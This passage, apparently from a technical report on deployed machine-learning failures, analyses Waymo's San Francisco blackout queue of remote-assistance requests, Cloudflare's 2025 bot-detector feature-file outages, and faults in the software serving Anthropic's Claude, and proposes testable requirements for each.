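D stands for assumptions about the surroundings, S for the specification of what the system does, and R for the requirement. The formula means that if D holds and the system behaves as S describes, the system will satisfy R. A failure under permitted conditions is a counterexample, because it shows that D and S are not enough to ensure R. A failure outside those conditions counts as spurious, though it may still show that the conditions need a clearer definition.

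Engineers first look for failures, usually in simulation, and group them by the obstacle that caused them, such as fog or a pedestrian's small size. They then change one or more of the formula's three parts and test again. They can change S by retraining the model or adding a fallback, D by making the permitted conditions more explicit, and R by stating more exactly what people need. Waymo's November update changed S, and its flood and freeway restrictions changed D.

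Bennaceur and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians, using YOLOv5, the same family of detectors as SMIRK. The original detector consistently missed children. They compared several changes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger version of the detector | Accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Retraining with 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0%, and successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
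| Brief retraining with 50 examples of failures | Almost no improvement |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| Explicit limits on visibility, delay and confidence | No measured effect |

The samples are small. Two collisions in 25 runs are compatible with a true collision rate anywhere between 1% and 26%. The original fog experiment used only five runs for each type of pedestrian. If the test after retraining was the same size, five successes out of five would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

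The researchers' explanation for the larger detector's late braking is also doubtful. They attribute it to longer processing time, but this rose by only 1.6 milliseconds per image. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres in that time.

They conclude that the car needed coordinated changes at several levels, not just better data. But in their results, retraining with pictures of children removed all the reported failures in the scenarios they retested, in both clear weather and fog. The case for the braking fallback would be stronger if they had tested it on new kinds of failure. They also don't report how often it made the car brake for no reason. They acknowledge that the evaluation didn't compare REAL with another method or involve any stakeholders, although stakeholders are supposed to decide which failures are acceptable.

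That last gap matters because changing D or R can make a failure disappear on paper. A developer whose car fails in fog can exclude fog, which protects people only if the car then really stays off foggy roads. With school buses, the law prevents Waymo from weakening R, and its cars can't avoid buses without giving up service at school times. The remaining option is to state the requirement more exactly and change the system to meet it. After the first violations, it might have read:

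> A vehicle that has stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm shall stay stopped until the lights are off and the arm is folded away, even if it predicts that it is blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

The January incident contradicts the assumption that remote agents identify school buses correctly. Engineers could add a requirement that two remote agents agree before a car may pass a possible school bus, and that the car stay stopped if they disagree or don't answer. This would prevent some violations, but it would need more staff and leave cars waiting longer in the road. Two agents looking at the same unclear picture might also make the same mistake.

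## Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

A rule that two remote agents must confirm every school bus would add to the work of a fairly small group. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They answer questions that the cars send, and a car can use or reject their advice. They don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many cars to request help at once, and the agents couldn't keep up.

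### From the first dark signals to the suspension

A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a human agent before going, and waits until someone answers.

Waymo (2026) described the evening to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services. The city's version is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes texts between the mayor and Waymo's co-chief executive. Together they give this sequence:

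| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 | Requests rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
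| 5:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about stalled cars |
| 8:24 | Waymo tells the mayor that all the locations he reported are clear |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that count as needing outside help under the CPUC's definition, or about two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives the number of stops as the number of stalled robotaxis, reporting more than 1,500. Some stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, and more than 96% of them all ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. Waymo knows of two more that first responders moved,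 while the city counts at least four.

The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, roughly three-quarters of the crossings involved no long stop. A report on individual crossings could therefore have made the cars' performance look quite good.

### How a small rise in requests causes long waits

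Waymo attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which created a backlog. Suppose N cars are driving, each makes r requests an hour, and c agents can each answer μ requests an hour. The agents can keep up only if requests arrive more slowly than they can answer them:

N × r < c × μ.

Waymo's accounts give neither the number of requests nor the length of the waits, so the figures in this example are assumptions. Let 20 agents serve 800 cars, which is close to Waymo's worldwide ratio, and let an answer take one minute on average. The agents can then give 1,200 answers an hour, or 1.5 for each car. If requests arrive at random and the time per answer also varies at random, the average waits are roughly these:

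| Requests per car per hour of driving | Average wait before an agent responds | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Under 1 second | 0 |
| 1.2 | 3 seconds | 1 |
| 1.4 | 15 seconds | 5 |
| 1.6 | Nearly 2 minutes | 36 |
| 2.0 | 9 minutes | 180 |
| 3.0 | 19 minutes | 380 |

A 14% rise, from 1.4 to 1.6 requests, makes the average wait about seven times as long. Agents have enough idle time to catch up after a busy minute until requests exceed the limit, when they have none.

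The queue then grows, but not without limit, because a waiting car sends no new requests. At two requests an hour per car, it levels off once 200 cars, a quarter of the fleet, have stopped, possibly in traffic lanes. Of these, 180 are waiting and 20 are getting an answer. The other 600 cars make 1,200 requests an hour, which is exactly the rate at which requests are answered.

Suspending the service doesn't end the problem immediately, because cars still have to pass dark signals to reach a depot or parking place. This may be one reason the city received most of its reports after 5:55.

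### Why tests of single cars would miss it

Suppose testers send one car through 10,000 dark signals while 20 agents have little else to do. The car gets each answer within seconds and never stalls. By the 3/n rule, the chance of a long stall is below 0.03% per signal. This bound applies to a car driving alone in a blackout, but not to 800 cars in the same one.

The missing factor is correlation between the cars. If 800 cars each make an average of one request an hour at unrelated times, the hourly total will usually be within about 60 of 800 and will practically never reach 1,200. A blackout raises the rate for hundreds of cars together, so it is a common-cause failure, like haze that makes both a camera network and its monitor fail.

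Experience with smaller outages can be misleading for the same reason. Waymo says its confirmation rule, which dates from its early deployment, worked well in smaller outages. In the example, suppose each car in a blackout makes six requests an hour and each of the others makes one. The agents can keep up when 50 cars are in the blackout and the fleet makes 1,050 requests an hour, but they fall behind when 100 cars are in it and the total rises to 1,300.

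Stalled cars also blocked one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points to pictures of robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis. An agent's answer doesn't help a car that can't move, so agents may have to free particular cars first. Smith suspects that treating each car as independent makes this difficult, and that poor handling of the queue can cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone would.

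A resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars had crowded the intersection outside his home. If five cars are in line, and each sends its request only when it reaches the front and then waits ten minutes for an answer, the last car leaves after 50 minutes, a delay that the table's average wait would not show.

The emergency hotline was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo blamed the same surge in requests for the slow answers. So the power cut also weakened the arrangement for removing stalled cars. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline during another emergency in June 2025, when they made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response.

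### The mobile network theory

In the first days after the outage, some experts suspected another cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had knocked out mobile networks and that experts thought the cars had lost contact with the agents. Smith also raised this possibility, but called it speculation and said he had not asked Waymo about its backup connections.

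Waymo later attributed the delays to the volume of requests and did not mention a network failure. An overloaded queue is enough to explain the long waits, and most of the cars eventually drove on. Poor reception in some streets could also have contributed, but no published evidence shows that it did. Network failure still matters for planning because an earthquake could cut power and communications together.

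The agents' location is unlikely to explain the waits, although some city supervisors suspected it was a problem because about half of the agents work in the Philippines. Waymo says a message typically takes about 250 milliseconds to reach its agents abroad and 150 to reach those in the United States. That difference of a tenth of a second is tiny compared with a backlog of several minutes.

### Waymo's account and its critics

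Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had recognised dark signals in the vast majority of situations, and that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking. At a city hearing in March, its representatives apologised and took responsibility for communication failures.

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, called the event an "operational management failure" and said it didn't appear to be a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as cars started having trouble. The distinction between operations and software is less clear than he suggests, because the software determined when a car asked for confirmation and what it did while waiting. Waymo's remedy changed both operations and software. Koopman later argued in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the question is whether the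 robotaxi and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together. That argument is more useful for writing requirements.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, argued that a blackout was foreseeable because California often loses power. She and Koopman want extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. The queue of requests supports their proposal, because doubling the fleet doubles the requests, so a staffing level that was safe for a small fleet may fail in a large one even if the cars are identical.

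### Requirements for a whole fleet

With illustrative figures, a requirement that covers these problems might read:

> When 800 cars are in service and traffic signals are out across a third of the city, agents shall begin to answer at least 99% of requests within 30 seconds. A car that has waited 60 seconds for an answer shall, without human help, cross when its sensors show that it is safe, or else leave the travel lane and park. If more than 5% of requests in any ten minutes go unanswered for longer than 30 seconds, the operator shall stop accepting rides.

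The first sentence sets a capacity for simultaneous requests. At three requests per hour of driving, 800 cars make 2,400 requests an hour. The operator therefore needs more than 40 agents, over twice as many as in the example, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day.

Waymo has chosen the cheaper option of reducing the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests and cross more decisively. It has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. But with fewer requests, agents have fewer chances to stop a dangerous crossing. To judge this trade-off, a regulator would need to know how often agents answered "no" in earlier outages, and Waymo's accounts don't include that figure.

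The time limit needs a fallback, because it achieves nothing if the car stays stopped afterwards. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has a written requirement of this kind. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told the Senate that if a remote specialist doesn't reply, for whatever reason, the truck's safety should not be affected. The truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This is the company's own description, not a test result.

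Parking is also harder for hundreds of cars in a city than for one truck. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic, and some cars took three or four hours to remove, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. A fallback that works for one car can therefore fail when many cars use it in the same place.

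Testing the requirement means exposing the whole fleet to one disturbance. A simulation would have to include the signals, the agents, the congestion and cars blocking one another. Operators could then check the simulation against drills with real agents and city dispatchers. Koopman has proposed mock disaster drills. Experience on the road can't replace drills, because a blackout counts as one trial however many cars drive through it. To show a 99% success rate, an operator would need about 300 independent blackouts without a failure.

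### What regulators required in 2026

On 9 January, Waymo refused to tell the California Public Utilities Commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it voluntarily disclosed the number of stops, but not where they happened or how long they lasted. In February, San Francisco asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises, and access to data on stops.

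California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. They must also submit a safety case that covers operations as well as the vehicle. The DMV can now limit the size of a fleet without withdrawing the permit. The 30-second rule took effect on 1 July.

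These rules address the hotline more directly than the queue of help requests from the cars. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists training and licence requirements for remote assistants, but no minimum capacity and no maximum wait for a response to a car's request.

Companies must report "immobilizations", including whether several of their cars were immobilized at once. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on site or remotely. That definition would exclude more than 96% of the long stops in December, even if a car had blocked a lane for half an hour before driving on. The CPUC's two-minute measure includes them, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports.

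After the Fourth of July, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". He asked for rules to keep disabled cars out of travel lanes and for tests showing that fleets can handle large events. The California Public Utilities Commission's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), dated 4 September, covers exemptions, permits, airports and similar matters but not disaster planning.

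On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo cars again blocked intersections. Waymo paused its service there at about 11 a.m., according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The software change for blackouts would not have helped, because it deals with dark signals, not flooded roads.

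## Cloudflare's bot detector and its limit of 200 features

In the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than its agents could answer them. A month earlier, on 18 November 2025, a limit in a computer program disrupted a much larger system, Cloudflare's network. The network stands between websites and their visitors, delivering pages faster and filtering out attacks. About 20% of all websites use it, according to a W3Techs figure in Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025). Much of the network returned error pages, on and off, for about three hours because a file that feeds a machine learning model had grown past the program's limit.

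### From a permission change to error pages

The model is part of Cloudflare's Bot Management product, which estimates whether a person or an automated program sent a web request. Cloudflare's *Bot scores* explains that a score of 1 means the request almost certainly came from a bot, and 99 means it almost certainly came from a human. Website owners can write rules that block requests with low scores. The model's inputs, called features, are traits of a request, and a feature file lists the ones the model should use. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network to react quickly to new bots.

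Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the outage through these steps:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing the permissions in a database cluster so that users could see descriptions of more tables.
2. The program that writes the feature file asks the database for the columns of one table. Its query gave the table's name but not the name of the database. Before the change, the answer covered only a database called "default". Afterwards it also covered the underlying tables in a second database, "r0".
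3. The program turned the extra rows into duplicate features, and the number in the file rose from about 60 to more than 200.
4. The bot module on each server reserves memory for the features in advance, to save time, and accepts at most 200.
5. The module detected that the file was too long, but the code didn't say what to do next. It called `unwrap`, a function in the Rust programming language that stops the program if it receives an error instead of a value.
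6. Requests that depended on the module failed with an HTTP 5xx code, which means a fault on the server.

Prince says that the file doubled in size, but twice 60 features is 120, which is within the limit of 200. The number of features must have more than tripled to exceed the limit, and he doesn't explain how.

The weak point was the bot detector's dependence on data that another system controlled. *Hidden technical debt in machine learning systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) lists data dependencies and configuration among the risks that make learned systems expensive to maintain. Programmers have tools that show which pieces of code rely on each other, but dependencies on data are harder to detect. A permission change is hard to recognize as a change to a bot detector, and an engineer who reviewed only the detector's code would have found nothing new.

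### A failure boundary that one test could find

The failure boundary of Cloudflare's bot detector was a number in the code, unlike that of a pedestrian detector, which nobody can map. The module worked with 200 features and failed with 201, so one test with a 201-feature file would have exposed the missing error handling. A fixed memory limit is an exception to Littlewood and Strigini's point that engineers can't find a software failure by steadily increasing some stress.

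A clean operating record would not have predicted the failure. At one file every five minutes, a year without a failure is about 105,000 files. If those files were independent trials, the chance of failure would be no more than about 1 in 35,000 per file. But the permission change altered the process that produced the files, and within hours every new file was too long.

### An error page or a score of zero

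Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy, the program that receives web requests and passes them on, to a new one. The same file broke both versions. The new one returned errors, and the old one kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero.

A filter fails closed if it blocks everything when it can't decide, and fails open if it lets everything through. The new proxy failed closed. That was a poor fallback because the bot score is only one of several aids, and a website can serve pages without it. The old proxy could fail either way, depending on how a customer had written a rule. Zero is outside the 1 to 99 scale, and Cloudflare defines it as "not computed" and warns that it doesn't mean a request is safe or human. But a rule that blocks scores below 30 also blocks zero.

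An older copy of Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* suggested exactly that rule. By April 2026, Cloudflare also suggested a pair of rules that block a score of exactly 1 and challenge scores from 2 to 29, neither of which applies to zero. During the outage, the effects would have been these:

| Proxy | Customer's rule | Human visitors | Malicious bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Traffic depends on the bot module | Error page | Error page |
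| Old | Block scores below 30 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Old | Block 1, challenge 2 to 29 | Admitted | Admitted |
| Old | No rule uses the score | Admitted | Admitted as usual |

A shop with the second rule would have turned away all its customers, though its own servers would have shown no fault. With the third rule, it would have stayed open but without protection from programs that try stolen passwords or copy its prices. The owner would have had difficulty noticing, because the proxy reported no errors.

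Failing closed is the right choice for some products. Cloudflare Access, which checks people's identity before letting them into a company's internal applications, also broke that day. Prince reports that everyone whose login failed saw an error page and never reached the application. That was inconvenient, but a login system that failed open would have admitted intruders.

As another fallback, some customers changed their entries in DNS, the internet's address book, so that visitors went directly to their own servers. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, dates the first such changes to about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. The social network X switched at about 13:40 and became reachable again, but the network delay measured from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. Customers who switched also lost Cloudflare's bot protection.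 The next day, Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) quoted advice to use more than one DNS provider and to divide applications so that one supplier's outage doesn't spread. An auditor who lists external components, as Owotogbe and colleagues recommend, would at least have found the dependency on Cloudflare beforehand.

### Why the diagnosis took hours

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in Prince's timeline. Engineers stopped distributing new feature files at 14:24 and had a correct file in place worldwide by 14:30.

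One reason for the delay was that the fault came and went. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and the file, which was refreshed every five minutes, was bad only if the query ran on an updated part. If half the cluster was updated and the query ran on a random part, each new file had an even chance of being bad, so about half of the refreshes would have switched the network between working and failing. ThousandEyes reported that tests of one service succeeded at 11:35, failed at 11:40 and succeeded again at 11:45. Ordinary software faults rarely repair themselves, so the engineers suspected an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down at the same time, and this seemed to confirm their suspicion.

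Updating the database gradually was a sensible precaution, but it only made the symptoms harder to interpret. It didn't limit the damage, because each bad file still went to the whole network at once.

Error reporting added to the confusion. Cloudflare's debugging tools automatically attach extra information to unhandled errors, and there were so many errors that this used a large amount of processor time and slowed responses. Engineers would also expect slow servers during an attack that floods a network with traffic, though Prince doesn't say how much this delayed the diagnosis. The first visible symptom, a slow storage service called Workers KV, was misleading too, so the engineers first tried to manage its traffic. At 13:05 they moved Workers KV and Access to the old proxy, where the fault did less harm.

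The outage also blocked some of the ways to fix it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan published in December, says that security systems kept staff from tools they needed and that some internal systems were down. Customers had trouble reaching Cloudflare's control panel because its login page uses Turnstile, the company's bot test, which had failed. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the control panel until about 15:30.

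### Requirements for a model's input file

With illustrative figures, a requirement that covers these failures might read:

> Before using a new feature file, a server shall check that it lists 40 to 200 features, that none appears twice, and that the scores for 1,000 stored sample requests stay within set limits. If a check fails, the server shall keep its last accepted file and raise an alarm. If it has no accepted file less than 24 hours old, it shall mark requests as unscored and handle them as each customer has chosen. Each new file shall run on 1% of servers for five minutes before the rest receive it. Error reporting shall use at most 5% of a server's processor time.

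The first sentence requires a company to check its own files as carefully as a stranger's. Prince promised after the outage that Cloudflare would check the configuration files it generates the way it checks user input. The test for duplicates matters as much as the limit. If the file had only doubled to 120 features, the module would have accepted it, and the model might have produced wrong scores without raising an error. The stored sample requests are meant to catch that kind of fault.

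Raising the limit from 200 to 1,000 features would have prevented this outage, but a file with more features than that could still cause one. Servers have finite memory, so some limit has to remain, and engineers need to decide what happens when a file exceeds it.

Keeping the last accepted file is usually the best fallback because bots change little in a few minutes. Sculley and colleagues similarly recommend keeping versioned copies of unstable inputs, so that a change in one system can't immediately alter another. But a copy becomes less useful as bots adapt, so the requirement sets a maximum age. The server also has to store the copy locally because it may be unable to fetch one during an outage.

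### Slow releases and fast attackers

Cloudflare already released its software in stages, starting with its own employees and then moving to free users and larger groups of customers. It exempted configuration and data because attackers move quickly. The exemption had caused trouble in 2019, when a firewall rule with a badly written search pattern used up the processors on servers worldwide and caused a 27-minute outage (Graham-Cumming, 2019, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*). The rule wasn't urgent, but firewall rules skipped the stages by design, and 99% of such changes reached every machine within 2.29 seconds, whereas a software release could take days. Cloudflare promised to release firewall rules in stages too, except in response to active attacks.

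The conflict is real but small for the feature file. Suppose a new file makes every request fail. If it runs on 1% of servers for five minutes before an automatic check withdraws it, the damage equals about three seconds of a complete outage. Most customers would receive protection against new bots five minutes later, but that probably wouldn't make the frequent updates pointless, as a delay of several days would. A company might reasonably accept more risk for a rule against an attack already in progress.

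An automatic check that counted only failed requests would have approved the bad file on the old proxy, where it caused no errors. A better check would also compare the distribution of bot scores with that of the previous file, and would detect that every request had scored zero. Cloudflare produced 288 files a day, and each needs its own trial, because during the outage a bad file could follow a good one five minutes later.

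Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) objects more generally that any change can break a system, but engineers can't treat every change the same. They have to judge which changes are risky, and they will sometimes be wrong. This is a good argument for making staged release the default, since engineers then have to justify only the exceptions.

### The outage of 5 December

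Cloudflare's network failed again on 5 December, before the company had finished its repairs. Customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic lost service for 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025). Engineers were protecting customers from a newly published weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. To do this, they raised the limit on how much of each request servers hold in memory from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, and they released this change gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off through a separate system that reaches every server within seconds.

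They did so with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. Nobody had ever used it on this type of rule. The old proxy skipped the rule correctly, then looked for the result the rule would have produced and crashed because there was none. The error had been in the code for years.

This time the new proxy kept working and the old one failed, so neither version was a dependable backup for the other. The kill switch was itself a safety device, and Prince had promised "more global kill switches" in November as one of four remedies. The others were stricter checks on generated files, limits on the resources that error reports can use, and a review of how every proxy module fails. A kill switch needs tests on every kind of rule it may have to disable and, when there is no emergency, a staged release.

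After the second outage, Cloudflare stopped all changes to its network until it could better contain and reverse them. It promised that a corrupt or oversized file would no longer cause the proxy to drop requests, and said some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

### What Cloudflare has changed since

In spring 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had completed the repair plan. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration and data files in stages, monitors their effects and withdraws them automatically if something goes wrong. If a server can't read a new bot file, it keeps the old one, and if it has no old one, it lets traffic through. The company has banned `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts, and its rules require services to check the state of the systems they depend on. AI tools review code for violations. Staff also have backup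 access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it on 7 April.

Cloudflare predicts that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is plausible, but the company's report describes no test in which engineers deliberately released a bad file. The rule for bot files covers only those that a server can't read, so monitoring would have to catch a readable file with wrong contents. Letting traffic through suits a news site better than a shop under attack, but the report doesn't mention the choice between failing open and failing closed that Cloudflare had suggested in December.

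The repair work caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that engineers were replacing a risky manual procedure for removing customers' blocks of internet addresses. The new program was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left the filter's value empty, and the database service returned every block. The program began deleting them, but it worked gradually, so engineers were able to stop it after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks. Full recovery took more than six hours.

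As in November, a query without an effective filter had returned too much, and the program that received the results used them without checking them. A limit on how many blocks the program could delete in one run, unless a person approved more, would have stopped it much sooner. Checking the format would not have helped, because every block on the list was genuine.

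## Faults in the software that serves Claude

When Cloudflare's bot detector failed, many visitors saw error pages. Users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, had a less visible problem in August and September 2025 and again in March and April 2026, when they kept getting answers but often worse ones. Both times, Anthropic traced the complaints to the software around the models, which chooses a server for each request, turns the model's probabilities into words, and gives the model instructions and earlier messages. Changes to this software can make answers worse even if the model stays the same.

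### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. The first sent requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens (words or parts of words), a feature Anthropic had not yet released. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests sent many more short ones to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

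About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting even a small share of requests can affect many users. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted, if each message is routed independently. But follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had much worse service than others. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished deploying the fix on 18 September.

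The second fault began on 25 August with a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault was in the compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip. The fault could drop the most suitable token from consideration. Anthropic confirmed it on the model Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. Engineers reversed the change on Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and on Opus 3 on 12 September. Anthropic did not publish the share of traffic affected by the second or third fault.

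### How the most probable token disappeared

The software picks each token at random from the most likely candidates, according to Claude's probabilities. At a setting called temperature zero, it should always pick the most likely token.

Claude's software calculated these probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format. The TPU's processor natively uses 32 bits, so the compiler could convert some steps to 32 bits to save time. As a result, steps that should have produced the same most probable token ran at different levels of precision.

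As a simplified example of how a token can disappear, suppose one step computes the highest probability as 0.4010 in 32 bits, and the next keeps only tokens whose probability in bf16, a 16-bit format, is at least that value. Neighbouring bf16 numbers near 0.4 are about 0.002 apart, so the most likely token's probability rounds to 0.4004 and the software discards the token.

Anthropic's engineers noticed in December 2024 that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove a mismatch in precision. They then removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

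But the workaround had also hidden a fault in a method called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly by allowing errors among the least probable of those it returns, where errors should hardly matter. With certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a server processes together), the method returned completely wrong results. If the correct token has a probability of 95% and two others have 3% and 2%, and the method drops the correct one, the software can choose only between the other two.

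The fault was hard to find because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were on. Engineers replaced the approximate method with an exact one and ran more steps at 32-bit precision. The approximation had originally been used for speed, but they found that the exact method was no longer prohibitively slow.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

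The second set of faults affected Claude Code and two related products. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the faults did not affect the API that developers use to reach the models directly.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. At high effort, Claude sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster. Users noticed the difference, and Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

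On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code resumed old sessions. Servers cache a processed copy of a conversation so that they don't have to reprocess all of it for each new message, and they discard the copy after an hour without activity. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* gives the extreme example of a 900,000-token conversation, which the servers would have to reprocess in full when the user returned.

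Anthropic intended to delete Claude's older reasoning only once, when a user resumed such a session, but a programming error made the software delete it again on every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The repeated deletions also made the cached copies useless, which Anthropic believes used up customers' allowances faster. The change was meant to save processing, but it probably increased it. Anthropic fixed the error on 10 April.

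On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It had found no loss of quality in several weeks of testing. One evaluation in a broader set then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. It doesn't say whether 3% means percentage points, or how many questions the evaluation contained. If the broader set was large, one poor result could be due to chance, though a similar drop in two models makes that less likely.

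### The part played by speed and cost

| Fault | Published reach or effect | Resource involved |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | A change in load balancing made it worse |
| Corrupted output | None given | A speed optimisation caused it |
| Lost tokens | None given | Engineers had chosen an approximate method for speed |
| Lower reasoning effort | Slightly worse results in internal tests | Waiting time and customers' usage limits |
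| Deleted reasoning | None given | Waiting time and the cost of resuming sessions |
| Instruction to be brief | 3% drop on one evaluation | Number of tokens written |

Limited resources played some part in all six cases, but they explain some better than others. The routing fault existed before the change in load balancing. The compiler fault appeared when engineers tried to make the calculation more accurate, rather than to save computing resources.

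In 2025, Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. The first three faults are consistent with that statement, since nobody intended the results. But when Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort, it knowingly accepted slightly worse answers in return for speed. It told users about the change in a dialog box, but most kept the new default.

Some users suspected a shortage of computing power. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said demand had stretched its infrastructure but attributed the problems in Claude Code to specific technical causes. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) argues that subscriptions can't pay for full-effort reasoning. It cites one heavy user whose monthly usage would have cost $42,121 at on-demand prices, against a $400 subscription. That gap shows financial pressure,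 but on-demand prices are not Anthropic's costs, and the figures don't show why Anthropic made any particular change.

### Why evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations in 2025, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Suppose a programming task has 20 steps, a fault causes errors in 2% of steps, and Claude corrects 95% of those errors. About a third of tasks would then contain an error, but only about 2% would fail. The score on a benchmark that checks only the final result would fall by at most two points, while many users would see Claude make and correct mistakes.

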